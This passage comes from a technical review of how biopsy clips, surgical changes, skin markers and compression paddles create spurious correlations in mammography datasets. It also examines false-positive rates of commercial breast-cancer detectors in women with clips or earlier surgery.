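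Tsue and colleagues counted exams with a benign biopsy in the following 12 months as cancer-free. That makes the task harder and more realistic, but it does little to reduce the correlation between clips and cancer, because the exam comes before the biopsy that would place any clip. Including women with benign biopsies balances the dataset only if it also includes their later exams, where the clips can appear.

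### How surgery weakens the correlation

Because surgeons normally remove a cancer's clip while benign biopsy sites keep theirs, an archive gains many cancer-free exams with clips over time.

Suppose a hospital places clips in 1,000 women, 250 of whom have cancer, and each woman has one mammogram soon after the biopsy. At first, 25% of the exams with a clip come from women with cancer. The 250 women then have surgery, which removes their clips, while the other 750 return for a mammogram every year. After five annual rounds, the archive holds 4,750 exams with a clip, and the share from women with cancer has fallen to 5.3%. After ten rounds, it is 2.9%. This assumes that none of the 750 women develops cancer.

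An archive covering only a few years can therefore have a much stronger correlation than a longer one from the same hospital. Even after ten years, the share is about three times the cancer rate that Tsue and colleagues found in American screening exams (0.9%), because the archive still contains the 250 exams from before surgery. Surgery can also create a weak correlation in the opposite direction, because if a cancer returns years later, the exam that reveals it usually shows no biopsy clip from the first cancer.

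### A worked example

A hypothetical archive holds screening exams from 100,000 women. A clip is visible in 10% of the exams, and 8 women per 1,000 have cancer whether or not they have a clip. That makes 80 cancers among the 10,000 exams with a clip and 720 among the 90,000 without.

Now take a rule that ignores the tissue and scores an exam 1 if it shows a clip and 0 if it doesn't. Counting a tie as half a win, its AUC is

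AUC = 0.5 + (*c* − *n*) ÷ 2,

where *c* is the share of cancer exams with a clip and *n* is the share of cancer-free exams with one. Both shares are 10% here, so the AUC is 0.5.

To get more cancers, the developers add 800 exams taken between biopsy and surgery. All 800 show a clip and have a cancer label. They make up less than 1% of the enlarged archive but half of its cancers. Of the 10,800 exams with a clip, 880 (8.1%) now have a cancer label, compared with 0.8% of exams without one. Clips are present in 55% of the cancer exams and 10% of the rest, which raises the AUC of the clip rule to 0.725.

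On the original screening population, the rule's AUC is again 0.5. A network that had learned the full association would multiply the odds of cancer by 11 for every woman with a clip, although 9,920 of those 10,000 women don't have cancer.

The developers might try to repair the archive by adding exams taken after benign biopsies, perhaps three for each added cancer. The table includes this case and another in which they add no exams and take all the cancer-free exams from women who have never had a biopsy.

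| Archive | Cancer exams with a clip | Cancer-free exams with a clip | Prevalence with a clip | Prevalence without | AUC of the clip alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening exams only | 10% | 10% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.5 |
| With 800 cancer exams from after biopsy | 55% | 10% | 8.1% | 0.8% | 0.725 |
| With a further 2,400 exams from after benign biopsies | 55% | 12% | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0.714 |
| Screening exams only, cancer-free women never biopsied | 10% | 0% | 100% | 0.8% | 0.55 |

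The benign exams barely help because they add only 2,400 clips among about 100,000 cancer-free exams. The developers would need 99,200 benign exams with clips to bring the AUC back to 0.5. Discarding the 800 post-biopsy exams would also bring it back to 0.5, in a single step.

The last row shows that AUC can understate the problem. The clip rule barely beats chance because 90% of the cancers have no clip. But every exam with a clip contains cancer, so a network could score them all close to 1 without making a mistake in training. In the clinic, the same network would wrongly flag nearly every woman with an old benign biopsy.

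Enrichment alone doesn't create this correlation. If the developers kept every cancer from the first archive and a random quarter of the cancer-free exams, prevalence would roughly quadruple both among exams with clips and among those without. The shares *c* and *n* would stay at 10%, and the AUC would stay at 0.5.

### EMBED

Clips could become correlated with cancer labels in EMBED by any of the routes described above. Jeong and colleagues included women aged 18 or older with at least one mammogram at any of four Emory hospitals between 2013 and 2020, and they list no exclusion for earlier biopsy or surgery. Of the 364,896 exams, 83,387 are diagnostic. The archive has no single cancer label, so researchers build their own from the BI-RADS categories and the pathology results recorded for each finding, which include results from lumpectomies and mastectomies.

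The BI-RADS 6 exams are about 0.4% of the training and validation part, but they could make up a large share of its cancer exams. The full archive has 3,733 women with cancer, and this part holds 80% of the patients, so it should include about 3,000 of those women. Suppose a developer takes one exam from before the biopsy for each of them, adds all 1,088 BI-RADS 6 exams, and labels all of these exams as cancer. If every BI-RADS 6 exam shows a clip, and 10% of the other exams do, then 34% of the cancer exams show a clip, and a rule that uses only the clip would have an AUC of about 0.62. Both clip rates are assumptions, so this is only a rough estimate.

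The archive has some data on clips because radiologists at Emory could attach a "Biopsy Clip" code to a finding, although Jeong and colleagues don't report how often they did. The codes probably miss many clips. Most screening exams are negative and have no coded findings, so an old clip in a normal breast may go unrecorded, while a clip next to a known cancer can be coded with that finding. Counting clips by these codes could therefore make the correlation between clips and cancer look stronger than it is in the images.

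Schueppert, Glocker and Roschewitz (2024), in *Radio-Opaque Artefacts in Digital Mammography*, hand-labelled five types of device artefact in EMBED, but not clips. Their screening task shows how a label can correlate with clips even when cancer doesn't. They treated BI-RADS 1 exams as normal and all higher categories as positive, along with any image with pathology-confirmed cancer. A radiologist who mentions an old clip in an otherwise normal breast would probably choose category 2, benign, which this rule counts as positive.

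The proportion of data in the positive class varies widely between studies of the same archive. It is 24% of images for Schueppert and colleagues and 8% of patients in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used standard views from both screening and diagnostic exams and reports a prevalence of 3.37%. In *Mammo-AGE*, which estimates a breast's age from mammograms, 553 of 58,983 exams (0.9%) were of women diagnosed with cancer within one year. These percentages refer to different units and selections, so they aren't directly comparable, but they vary enough that a clip count from one study would be weak evidence about the others.

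### The RSNA challenge set

The dataset that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) released for a public competition in 2023 has much stricter rules. Trivedi, Vazirabad and colleagues report in *Open-Source Dataset for the RSNA Screening Mammography Cancer Detection Challenge* that it contains only screening exams, one per woman, from Emory and from BreastScreen Victoria in Australia. An exam counts as cancer only if the radiologist gave it BI-RADS 0 (more imaging needed) and a biopsy or operation then proved cancer. The organisers also removed stray diagnostic views. A cancer exam in this set therefore shouldn't show the clip from its own biopsy.

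Clips from earlier biopsies can still appear. The cancer-free group doesn't exclude women who have had a biopsy before, and it includes 1,188 exams that led to a benign biopsy. At Emory, women with a history of breast cancer were eligible, while the Australian programme doesn't screen women who have had breast cancer in the past five years. The metadata has a field for implants but none for clips.

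Trivedi and colleagues took the Emory half of the set from EMBED. That half and EMBED share a hospital system, scanners and clip practice, but differ in their rules for selecting exams. If researchers counted clips by cancer status in both, most of any difference between the counts should come from those rules.

### OPTIMAM

Goldring and colleagues state that each screening episode in OPTIMAM includes images and data from the initial visit, further assessments and surgical outcomes. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* adds that the database keeps collecting new images of the same women. For most years, it includes all women with cancer and 25% of those without. As the worked example showed, that sampling shouldn't create a correlation between clips and cancer labels if the 25% are chosen at random, but the assessment images and later exams could.

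*Enabling AI research, development and validation using the OPTIMAM mammography imaging database* (Ward, Warren and colleagues, 2023) lists 71,898 studies for 17,986 malignant cases, about four per case, and 1,009,856 studies for 377,897 normal cases, about 2.7 per case. Assessment visits and follow-up after treatment may explain some of the extra studies for malignant cases. A developer who labelled every study of a malignant case as cancer would give that label to some images taken after the biopsy and some taken after the operation.

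Careful filtering seems to remove most assessment images. Goldring and colleagues dropped magnified images and those taken with small paddles, and fewer than 100 of the remaining 40,204 studies contained anything other than standard views. But a mammogram taken after a biopsy would pass this filter if it used only standard views.

Some images in the OPTIMAM database show clips. *Convolutional Networks and Transformers for Mammography Classification* used a subset of the database with images from 6,000 women, 3,970 of whom had cancers found at screening, and discarded images with clips, implants and other artefacts. Discarding these images stops a network from learning to associate clips with cancer, but also from learning that a clip can be harmless. Training therefore won't correct any tendency to mistake clips for calcifications when the network is used in a clinic.

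### CMMD, CBIS-DDSM and VinDr-Mammo

Goldring and colleagues compared the metadata of nine mammography datasets, including these three. Their comparison covers breast density, family history and how subtle a lesion is, but has no entry for clips.

CMMD, a Chinese database, has 1,775 studies, and *Mammo-AGE* notes that a biopsy confirmed every benign and malignant label. Because every woman in the dataset had a biopsy, the correlation between clips and cancer depends on when she had her mammogram. If all the mammograms came before the biopsy, clips should be rare in both classes. If women with cancer had their mammograms while awaiting surgery, and women with benign lesions had theirs before the biopsy, a clip could be almost enough to identify the label.

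CBIS-DDSM is a cleaned-up version of an older American collection. *Impact of multi-source data augmentation on performance of convolutional neural networks* reports that it contains 3,565 lesions, labelled benign or malignant from pathology. The images are scans of film mammograms (*Enhancing Breast Lesion Detection in Mammograms via Transfer Learning*), so many probably predate the routine use of clips.

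VinDr-Mammo, from Vietnam, uses BI-RADS categories 1 to 5, so its cancer labels cannot come from category 6. *Mammo-AGE* treated the dataset's 85 category 5 exams as cancers. The radiologist who assigns the category can see the clip. If she recognises an old benign biopsy site and gives the exam category 2, clips could become associated with a low score.

### Counts of clips by cancer status

Ambinder and colleagues counted clips in routine screening exams at Johns Hopkins. They didn't count clips separately in women with earlier breast surgery. Among the other women, a clip appeared in 20 of 184 exams with cancer (10.9%) and 2,473 of 21,596 exams without cancer (11.5%). By the formula above, the clip alone would have an AUC of 0.497. This is close to the starting point of the worked example, though 20 cancer exams with clips are too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

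The count describes women at a clinic that uses AI, not the exams that trained the software. The papers that introduce EMBED and the RSNA set contain no equivalent figures, even though both datasets have outcomes that researchers could match to clips. Schueppert and colleagues have shown a practical way to find other artefacts in EMBED. They labelled about 22,000 images by hand, trained a detector on them and ran it on the rest of the 398,458 images. A detector for clips would need higher resolution than one for implants, and researchers would have to check its errors separately in exams with and without cancer. If it mistook calcifications for clips, it would find too many clips among the cancers and create a false correlation.

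## What a commercial detector does with clips in routine screening

Ambinder and colleagues collected the Johns Hopkins screening exams to see how a commercial detector performs in women with clips or earlier breast surgery. Clips were about as common in women with cancer as in women without it, so raising the score for a clip would not help a detector tell the two groups apart in these exams. But the commercial detector gave its highest score category to cancer-free women with clips more than twice as often as to cancer-free women with neither clips nor earlier surgery.

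### The exams and the software

The detector was Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. The hospital introduced it in March 2024. The study covers screening exams from August 2024 to February 2025, all scored by version 1.7.4-A. Of 27,298 exams, 2,871 had missing data. The remaining 24,427 each came from a different woman. Ten specialist radiologists read these exams with access to Transpara's output and could overrule it.

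Transpara gives each exam a score from 1 to 98. ScreenPoint calls a score of up to 42 low, 43 to 74 intermediate, and 75 or more elevated. The software also marks up to two suspicious findings on each view.

Ambinder and colleagues sorted the women by searching the radiologists' reports for keywords. They found 2,493 women (10.2%) with a clip and no earlier breast surgery, 2,647 (10.8%) with earlier surgery, and 19,287 (79.0%) with neither. The surgery group included women with implants or breast reductions as well as women who had had a tumour removed. Some women in this group also had clips, so at least one woman in ten overall had one.

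That share comes from one American academic centre, and other screening populations may differ widely. *Effect of Benign Biopsy Findings on an Artificial Intelligence–Based Cancer Detector* (Zouzos, Milovanovic and colleagues, 2023) covers women screened in Stockholm. Hospital records showed a benign biopsy before the mammogram for only 64 (0.6%) of the 9,972 women without cancer.

### Accuracy in the three groups

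The table gives the Johns Hopkins results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. An exam counted as cancer-free if the woman had no confirmed breast cancer within a year.

| Measure | Clip, no surgery | Earlier surgery | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams with cancer | 20 | 21 | 164 |
| Cancers per 1,000 exams | 8.0 (5.2–12.4) | 7.9 (5.2–12.1) | 8.5 (7.3–9.9) |
| Sensitivity, elevated scores only | 40.0% (21.9–61.3) | 42.9% (24.5–63.5) | 49.4% (41.8–57.0) |
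| Sensitivity, intermediate or elevated | 90.0% (69.9–97.2) | 90.5% (71.1–97.3) | 92.1% (86.9–95.3) |
| False positive rate, elevated scores only | 6.2% (5.3–7.2) | 5.9% (5.1–6.9) | 2.7% (2.5–2.9) |
| False positive rate, intermediate or elevated | 47.9% (45.9–49.8) | 47.9% (46.0–49.9) | 35.6% (34.9–36.3) |
| Positive predictive value of an elevated score | 4.9% (2.5–9.4) | 5.5% (2.9–10.0) | 13.6% (11.1–16.6) |
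| Cancers that the software marked | 80.0% (58.4–91.9) | 81.0% (60.0–92.3) | 86.6% (80.5–91.0) |

The false positive rates come from thousands of exams, and the differences between women with clips and the reference group (women with neither a clip nor surgery) are far too large to be chance. The sensitivity figures are much weaker evidence because the clip group had 20 cancers, so each one changes sensitivity by five percentage points. Ambinder and colleagues describe sensitivity as preserved, but a true value of 75% would also be compatible with their data.

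The radiologists, reading with Transpara, missed 5 of the 20 cancers in women with clips and 10 of the 164 in the reference group. Fisher's exact test gives a P value of about 0.01 for this difference, but that doesn't show that the clips caused the misses. Across all three groups, half of the 18 missed cancers were found on MRI scans of women under high-risk surveillance. If women with clips had these scans more often, doctors would have found more of their cancers that a mammogram can't show, and more would have been counted as missed.

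### What an elevated score is worth

An elevated score multiplies the odds of cancer by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. That ratio is 0.494 ÷ 0.0269, or about 18, in the reference group and 0.400 ÷ 0.0623, or about 6, in the clip group. Even with only 20 cancers, the approximate confidence intervals (15 to 22 and 4 to 11) don't overlap.

Before the software scores the exam, the odds of cancer are about 1 to 117 in the reference group and 1 to 124 in the clip group. After an elevated score, they rise to about 1 to 6 in the reference group and 1 to 19 in the clip group. A radiologist who has learned to expect one cancer in every seven exams with elevated scores should expect about one in twenty when the woman has a clip.

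Most of this difference comes from false positives. At the reference group's false positive rate, about 66 of the 2,473 cancer-free women with clips would have had an elevated score. The actual number was 154, an excess of 88. Without that excess, 8 of the 74 exams with elevated scores would have been from women with cancer, or 10.8% instead of 4.9%. At the lower threshold, the same calculation gives 881 expected false positives, compared with the actual 1,184.

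ScreenPoint tells its customers to expect 167 cancers per 1,000 elevated exams. At that rate, the 162 elevated exams in the clip group would have included 27 cancers, more than the whole clip group had. They included 8, or 49 per 1,000. Clips don't account for all of the shortfall, because the reference group's rate of 136 per 1,000 was also below the company's figure.

Cancer was still rare among women with clips and low scores. Two of these 1,291 women had cancer, compared with 13 of 12,324 in the reference group.

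The radiologist decides whom to call back, so a falsely elevated score doesn't necessarily lead to a false recall. Ambinder and colleagues warn that elevated scores could increase recalls among women with clips without finding more cancers, but they don't report recall rates by group.

### Age, density and the wording of reports

The women with clips were slightly older than the reference group (average age 62 against 60) and more often had dense breasts (64.0% against 55.1%). Both differences could affect the scores. In a study described in Diagnostic Imaging, women with extremely dense breasts had 2.8 times the odds of a false-positive AI score compared with women with fatty breasts, and women aged 61 to 70 also had more false positives.

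But these differences are too small to explain the excess. If the false positive rate in dense breasts were 2.8 times the rate in all other breasts, the additional dense breasts in the clip group would raise its overall rate from 2.7% to about 2.9%, not to 6.2%. A two-year difference in age could explain the excess only if the false positive rate rose more than sixtyfold per decade.

Age may explain more of the excess in the surgery group, which was eight years older than the reference group. A rise of about 2.7 times per decade of age would be enough to explain it. An effect of that size may be realistic. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* reports that setting the thresholds of three AI systems using only women aged 40 to 49 inflated false positive rates in the full screening population by 130% to 232%.

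The way the researchers found the clips could also have inflated the rate. They relied on reports that radiologists wrote after seeing Transpara's marks. A radiologist who sees a mark on a clip has a reason to mention the clip, but may not mention an old clip in an unmarked exam. Women with unmentioned clips would end up in the reference group. For this to explain the entire excess, however, the radiologists would have had to mention every clip in the exams with elevated scores and leave out about 2,500 clips in the others, or half of all the clips. Selective reporting probably contributed to the excess but is unlikely to be the main cause.

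### The old lesion, the scar or the clip

The lesion that led to the biopsy may still be in the breast. Zouzos and colleagues provide evidence that such lesions can trigger false alarms even without a clip. They ran Insight MMG, a detector from the South Korean company Lunit, on mammograms of 10,889 women and counted an exam as flagged if it scored above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The software flagged 3.5% of healthy women without a benign biopsy, 11% of healthy women who had one before or after the mammogram, and 84% of women with cancer.

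The women who had their biopsy after the mammogram are the most informative group, because their images couldn't show a scar or clip from that biopsy. The software still flagged 17 of the 104 (16%) who had the biopsy within six months of the mammogram. It was reacting to the tissue that led to the biopsy or to something else in the breast.

Among women who had already had a biopsy, the software flagged 3 of 9 in the first six months after the biopsy, 2 of 39 between six months and two years, and none of 16 after that. This decline fits a reaction to healing tissue better than a reaction to metal, because a clip doesn't change over time. But the numbers are very small, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Zouzos and colleagues also didn't record which women had clips.

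Zouzos and colleagues compared the software with the two radiologists who had originally read each exam. Among women with complete records, the software flagged 3.6% of those with no biopsy and 8.5% (5 of 59) of those with an earlier benign biopsy. One of the radiologists flagged 2.8% and 8.5% of the same groups, even though radiologists normally had access to the biopsy history. Zouzos and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that changes left by the biopsy had not affected the software, but the same changes could have affected the radiologist too. A better inference is that some of these breasts looked suspicious even to someone who could recognise a clip.

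At Johns Hopkins, the clip and surgery groups had almost identical false positive rates at both thresholds. The surgery group includes women with and without clips, so this suggests that altered tissue may matter more than metal. But surgery can also leave scars, surgical clips or implants, which could have produced a similar rate for different reasons.

Transpara sometimes marks the clip itself. Ambinder and colleagues show one cancer-free exam in which it marked a metal clip, with a score of 72, and another in which it marked a gel clip, scoring 70 on both views. In a third, it marked a surgical scar, with scores of 53 and 49. These scores are all in the intermediate range, so the examples don't show why other exams were rated elevated. Transpara doesn't mark every clip. In one woman with cancer, it correctly marked the tumour but not a clip in the same breast.

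A detector could also mark a clip by mistake, since detectors often mark small, bright benign objects. At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), Shahrvini, Wood and colleagues ran an earlier Transpara version, 1.7.1, on 3,183 tomosynthesis exams. According to AuntMinnie's *False-positive DBT findings differ between AI, radiologists*, 40% of the findings that only the software flagged in false-positive exams were benign calcifications. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, calcifications made up about 45% of 304 false-positive marks, and areas of increased density another third. The second radiologist corrected 63% of the errors on coarse benign calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses. If the same pattern holds for clips, radiologists may find it harder to dismiss a mark on a swollen gel plug than one on a bare metal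 clip.

One finding from Johns Hopkins fits the distractor explanation. Among cancer-free women with clips, 57.8% of those with elevated scores had dense breasts, compared with 65.2% of the others (P = 0.04). Ambinder and colleagues suggest that a clip, or the changes around it, may stand out more against less dense tissue. They found no such difference in the surgery group. Women with false elevated scores were also older and less often White (52.6% against 65.1% in the clip group), and a clip alone can't explain these differences.

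Of the exams with clips, 6.5% had elevated scores and 51.8% had low scores. If Transpara had learned a strong shortcut and treated a clip as near-proof of cancer, most of these exams would have had elevated scores. A weaker shortcut remains possible, in which a clip raises every exam's score slightly and pushes borderline exams over the threshold. This should also push more cancers into the elevated category. A slightly smaller share of cancers had elevated scores in the clip group than in the reference group, but 20 cancers are too few to determine whether there is a weaker shortcut.

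The training data might help explain how the detector treats clips, but little about them is public. ScreenPoint describes the data for version 1.7.2 as biopsy-proven cancers, benign abnormalities and normal tissue, in a summary from US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records republished by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics (2022). The company doesn't state whether any of the images were taken after the biopsy.

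Leftover lesions, scars, and clips mistaken for lesions probably all contribute to the excess of false alarms among women with clips, but in unknown proportions. Ambinder and colleagues didn't examine which image features raised the scores, and they had no separate group of women who had a biopsy but no clip, so their study can't show how many of the false alarms the clips caused.

### How two marks per view can hide a cancer

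Transpara's limit of two marks per view could cause a false alarm to lead to a missed cancer. Suppose one view shows a clip that scores 72, a scar that scores 60 and a small tumour that scores 55, and that the software marks the highest-scoring findings first. It would mark the clip and the scar and leave the tumour unmarked, although 55 is well above the intermediate threshold. The radiologist would recognise both marked findings as harmless and might clear the exam. The software would mark the tumour in the other view only if it ranked higher there.

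This cancer would still count as detected in the exam-level sensitivity. In the clip group, 18 of 20 cancers were in exams with an intermediate or elevated score, but the software marked only 16 of them.

Ambinder and colleagues suggest that the two-mark limit may help explain why a lower share of cancers was marked in women with clips or earlier surgery, though their data limit how much it can explain. Clips or scars can use up both marks only if the exam contains at least two findings besides the cancer that score above the intermediate threshold, so the exam as a whole should also score above that threshold. Only two cancers in the clip group and two in the surgery group were unmarked in exams scoring above it. The reference group had nine, which biopsy clips and surgical scars can't explain unless the reports failed to mention them.

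### Two inconsistencies in the paper

Ambinder and colleagues conclude that an elevated score in women with clips or earlier surgery carried "roughly half the cancer risk" that it carried in other women. Their own figures give lower ratios, 0.36 for clips (4.9 ÷ 13.6) and 0.40 for surgery, and in their discussion they describe the predictive value as approximately one-third. Combining the intermediate and elevated categories doesn't give a half either, because the ratio is then about 0.7.

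The counts of false positives are also inconsistent. The text reports 154 in the clip group and 156 in the surgery group, but the table comparing these women's age, breast density and race lists 192 and 202. The table's false positives and true negatives add up to 2,586 exams in the clip group, which had only 2,493, and 2,843 in the surgery group, which had only 2,647. With the table's counts, the false positive rate for women with clips would be 7.4% instead of 6.2%, so the main finding would still hold. The comparisons of age, density and race are less certain because they come from that table.

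### Women with earlier breast surgery

The UCLA study also points to more false alarms after surgery. AuntMinnie reports that 37% of the false-positive exams flagged only by Transpara came from women with earlier breast surgical procedures, compared with 11% of those flagged only by radiologists. Harmless changes after surgery accounted for 12% of the findings that only the software flagged. These figures cover only false-positive exams, so they don't give the false positive rate among women with surgery. The women with the software's false positives were also older (60 on average against 52), so they had more time to have had surgery.

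Shahrvini and colleagues note that marks on harmless findings can slow radiologists down. Hall (2025), in *What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives with AI*, quotes their call for software that compares an exam with earlier ones to see whether a finding is stable. Radiologists already make this comparison, and a scar that has looked the same for five years rarely worries them, but a detector can't make it if it receives only the current images.

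According to Imaging Technology News (2021), detection software reduced recall rates when radiologists used it to read mammograms of women who had had breast-conserving treatment for cancer. This doesn't contradict the Johns Hopkins result, because the Johns Hopkins study compared women with and without surgery, while the 2021 study compared ways of reading mammograms after surgery. A detector may raise more false alarms in operated breasts than in others and still help radiologists, who also find such breasts difficult to read.

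*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 454 women who developed a cancer in the opposite breast and 454 matched women who didn't. The software detected 59.7% of the new cancers, and radiologists detected 53.5%. Because the new cancers were in the opposite breast, this sensitivity is little evidence of how the software handles scars and surgical clips next to a tumour.

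### What manufacturers report to the FDA

US rules for this class of software require manufacturers to test it on enough cases from important groups, including those defined by "clinically relevant confounders". The labelling must also summarise results by relevant factors, and the rules give medical history as an example. An earlier biopsy or operation seems to qualify.

ScreenPoint's public summaries include no results for women with clips, biopsies or earlier surgery. Version 1.7.2 is the closest to the one used at Johns Hopkins for which Innolitics provides a summary. ScreenPoint tested it on 10,690 exams, of which 1,472 contained cancer and 389 a benign abnormality. The summary describes the cancers by type and appearance and gives the women's ages. The FDA (2024) published a more detailed summary of version 2.1.0. ScreenPoint used 10,207 exams in its main test of this version and ran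 separate analyses by ethnicity, age, lesion size, lesion type, tissue diagnosis, breast density, and screening or diagnostic exam. It found no deviations in any of these groups.

ScreenPoint reports the sensitivity of elevated scores in version 2.1.0 at a specificity of 97%, or a false positive rate of 3%. The reference group at Johns Hopkins had a similar rate, 2.7%, with the older version. Women with clips had twice the nominal 3% rate, which can't be seen in a test that doesn't separate them from other women.

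Version 2.1.0 can also compare an exam with earlier ones and adjust its scores for suspicious regions. In ScreenPoint's tests on tomosynthesis, this raised the sensitivity of elevated scores from 67.1% to 74.9% at the same specificity. The comparison might also lower the score of a clip that has been in place for years, but the company gives no figures for women with such clips. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records a further clearance of version 2.1.0 in August 2026, so the Johns Hopkins results come from software that clinics may already be replacing.

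According to Innolitics, another manufacturer, DeepHealth, tested its detector, Saige-Dx, separately on women with implants and on exams of a single breast, and both tests met DeepHealth's criteria. The other subgroups Innolitics lists include age, density, breast size and lesion size, but not clips or earlier biopsies. These public summaries are short, and either company may have tested women with clips without publishing the results.

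## Skin markers, implants, pacemakers and compression paddles

Researchers know more about how larger device artefacts affect mammography classifiers than about how clips do. In 2024, Schueppert and colleagues hand-labelled five types of artefact in EMBED, the Emory archive: circular skin markers, triangular skin markers, breast implants, support devices such as pacemakers, and the structures of spot compression or magnification paddles, which spread or enlarge a small area of the breast. They did not include biopsy clips, so an image with only a clip counted as having no artefacts.

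### How artefacts go with results in EMBED

Schueppert and colleagues labelled 22,012 images, starting with a random set and then using a detector's predictions to find further examples and difficult negatives. The final detector had a mean AUC of 0.993. They ran it on all 398,458 images and found at least one artefact in 22% of them.

The detector was weakest on triangles. In the test set, it wrongly reported a triangle in 40 of 5,099 images. At that rate, about 3,000 of the 11,246 triangles it found in the full archive would be false. The real number is probably lower, because the labelled images included negatives chosen because they were difficult.

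The table uses the detector's counts. An image with two artefacts appears in two rows.

| Artefact | Normal images | Non-negative images | Share non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot compression | 6,734 | 27,370 | 80% |
| Triangular marker | 3,769 | 7,477 | 66% |
| Support device | 775 | 309 | 29% |
| Implant | 8,973 | 2,111 | 19% |
| Circular marker | 31,698 | 7,148 | 18% |
| None of the five | 251,805 | 57,699 | 19% |
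| All images | 301,416 | 97,042 | 24% |

Overall, 24% of images have a non-negative result, but compression images raise that figure. The images with none of the five artefacts are a better baseline, at 19%. Compared with that baseline, implants and circular markers make no difference to the chance of a non-negative result, while triangular markers more than triple it.

"Non-negative" includes every BI-RADS category above 1, so it doesn't mean cancer. About 3% of the women in EMBED had cancer, so most non-negative images probably don't show it. The paper also doesn't state how BI-RADS 0 (incomplete) was classified, which is neither 1 nor above 1.

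Triangles and spot compression belong mostly to the archive's diagnostic exams, so part of their association with non-negative results reflects the type of exam.

### Compression paddles

Spot compression has the strongest association with the label. Schueppert and colleagues write that nearly all compression images had a non-negative result, but a fifth were normal by their counts. In some of these cases, the extra view may have shown that a suspicious density was only overlapping tissue.

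Classifying images only by whether they show the paddle would give an AUC of about 0.63 in this archive, since 28% of non-negative images show one and 2% of normal images do. Using triangles instead would give 0.53, because triangles are much rarer.

Schueppert and colleagues excluded compression images when they trained and tested their screening classifier, so they measured the opportunity for a shortcut but not whether a network would learn it. Excluding these images is a sensible precaution for a screening model, but it depends on finding them, and the detector found 756 that EMBED's own tag had missed.

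### How one threshold fails a group

The screening classifier, a ResNet-18 network, learned to separate normal images from non-negative ones. Its AUC was 0.86 overall, and the same on images without artefacts and images with circles. It was lower on images with devices (0.83), triangles (0.79) and implants (0.72).

Schueppert and colleagues then chose one threshold for all images, at which sensitivity and specificity (the share of normal images that the classifier doesn't flag) were both 77.3%. At this threshold, the classifier flagged 736 of the 744 non-negative images with triangles, but it also flagged 321 of the 375 normal images with triangles, a specificity of only 14.4%.

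A group's specificity can fall to zero even if the classifier ranks its images perfectly. Suppose three normal images score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and two non-negative images score 0.40 and 0.50. A threshold of 0.35 separates them without error. If a marker adds 0.30 to all five scores, their order doesn't change and the AUC is still 1, but every score is now above 0.35, so specificity falls from 100% to zero.

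Such a shift can even be correct. If a classifier is well calibrated, 30% of the images it scores at 0.30 are non-negative. Its average score should then be about 0.66 for triangle images, compared with 0.18 for test images without artefacts. A threshold that works for images without artefacts will flag most images with triangles.

A rough calculation shows how much of the collapse this explains. Assume that the scores are calibrated and that their log-odds follow a bell curve in normal images and another, equally wide, in non-negative images. The AUC of a group gives the distance between its two curves in standard deviations:

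*d* = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *b* is the log-odds of the group's share of non-negative images, the curve for normal images has a mean of *b* − *d*²/2 and a standard deviation of *d*. With a threshold at log-odds *t*,

specificity = Φ((*t* − *b* + *d*²/2) ÷ *d*).

For triangles, an AUC of 0.79 gives *d* = 1.14, and a non-negative share of 66% gives *b* = 0.69. In images without artefacts, sensitivity and specificity are equal when *t* is about −1.50, which corresponds to a score of 0.18. The expected specificity for triangles is then Φ(−1.35), or 9%. The table compares these estimates with what Schueppert and colleagues measured.

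| Group | Test images | Share non-negative | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Specificity expected from calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No artefacts | 53,438 | 18% | 0.86 | 76.1% | 78.5% | 78% |
| Circular marker | 6,570 | 17% | 0.86 | 74.3% | 81.3% | 80% |
| Implant | 2,591 | 20% | 0.72 | 73.9% | 55.4% | 61% |
| Support device | 207 | 36% | 0.83 | 90.5% | 45.1% | 50% |
| Triangular marker | 1,119 | 66% | 0.79 | 98.9% | 14.4% | 9% |

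The estimates are close to the measured values in every group, so most of the differences in specificity follow from how common non-negative results were in each group and how well the classifier ranked that group's images. For triangles, the classifier raised its scores slightly less than the data justified.

That partly defends the classifier, but only on data like its training data. In a clinic where technologists put triangles on more women with harmless lumps, the same increase would be too large. A radiologist also learns very little from a flag on a triangle image. Among flagged triangle images, 70% were non-negative, compared with 66% of all triangle images. Among flagged images without artefacts, 44% were non-negative, compared with 18% of all images without artefacts.

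A separate threshold for images with triangle markers would raise specificity but lower sensitivity. On the same bell-curve assumption, the classifier could reach about 72% for both in this group. It would then miss more than a quarter of the non-negative images, instead of 1%, and few clinics would want that for women who mostly came with a lump they could feel.

### Triangles and circles

A triangle marks a symptom, so a higher score for an image with one may be legitimate, depending on the purpose of the model. The EMBED results can't show whether the classifier responded to the triangle itself, because Schueppert and colleagues didn't remove triangles from images and score the images again. The classifier may have responded to the lump under the triangle, if it was visible, or to other differences between diagnostic and screening exams.

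Their second classifier graded breast density in four classes. Triangles have no obvious connection with density, so any drop in accuracy they cause on this task should come from their effect on the image. The classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies in the four classes) was 0.78 with triangles and 0.80 without artefacts. Triangles therefore seem to degrade the image little, so their association with the label is the more likely cause of the score shift in the screening task.

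The density grades shifted slightly. The classifier put 22% of images with a triangle marker from the second-lowest density class into the class above, compared with 10% of images without artefacts. The triangle may have looked like dense tissue, or the women with lumps may have had breasts near the upper limit of their class.

The lower AUC for triangles in the screening task has several possible explanations. When every image in a group has a triangle, the triangle can't help the model rank them. The normal images are also harder to classify, because something in those breasts prompted an examination. And if an ultrasound scan influenced the BI-RADS category, a mammogram that looked normal could still have a non-negative label.

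Circles are a useful comparison because they are just as conspicuous, but the moles they mark have nothing to do with breast cancer. They appear in about a tenth of the archive, and the classifier performed equally well with and without them. A network can evidently learn to ignore a conspicuous object when it is trained on many examples and the object is not associated with cancer.

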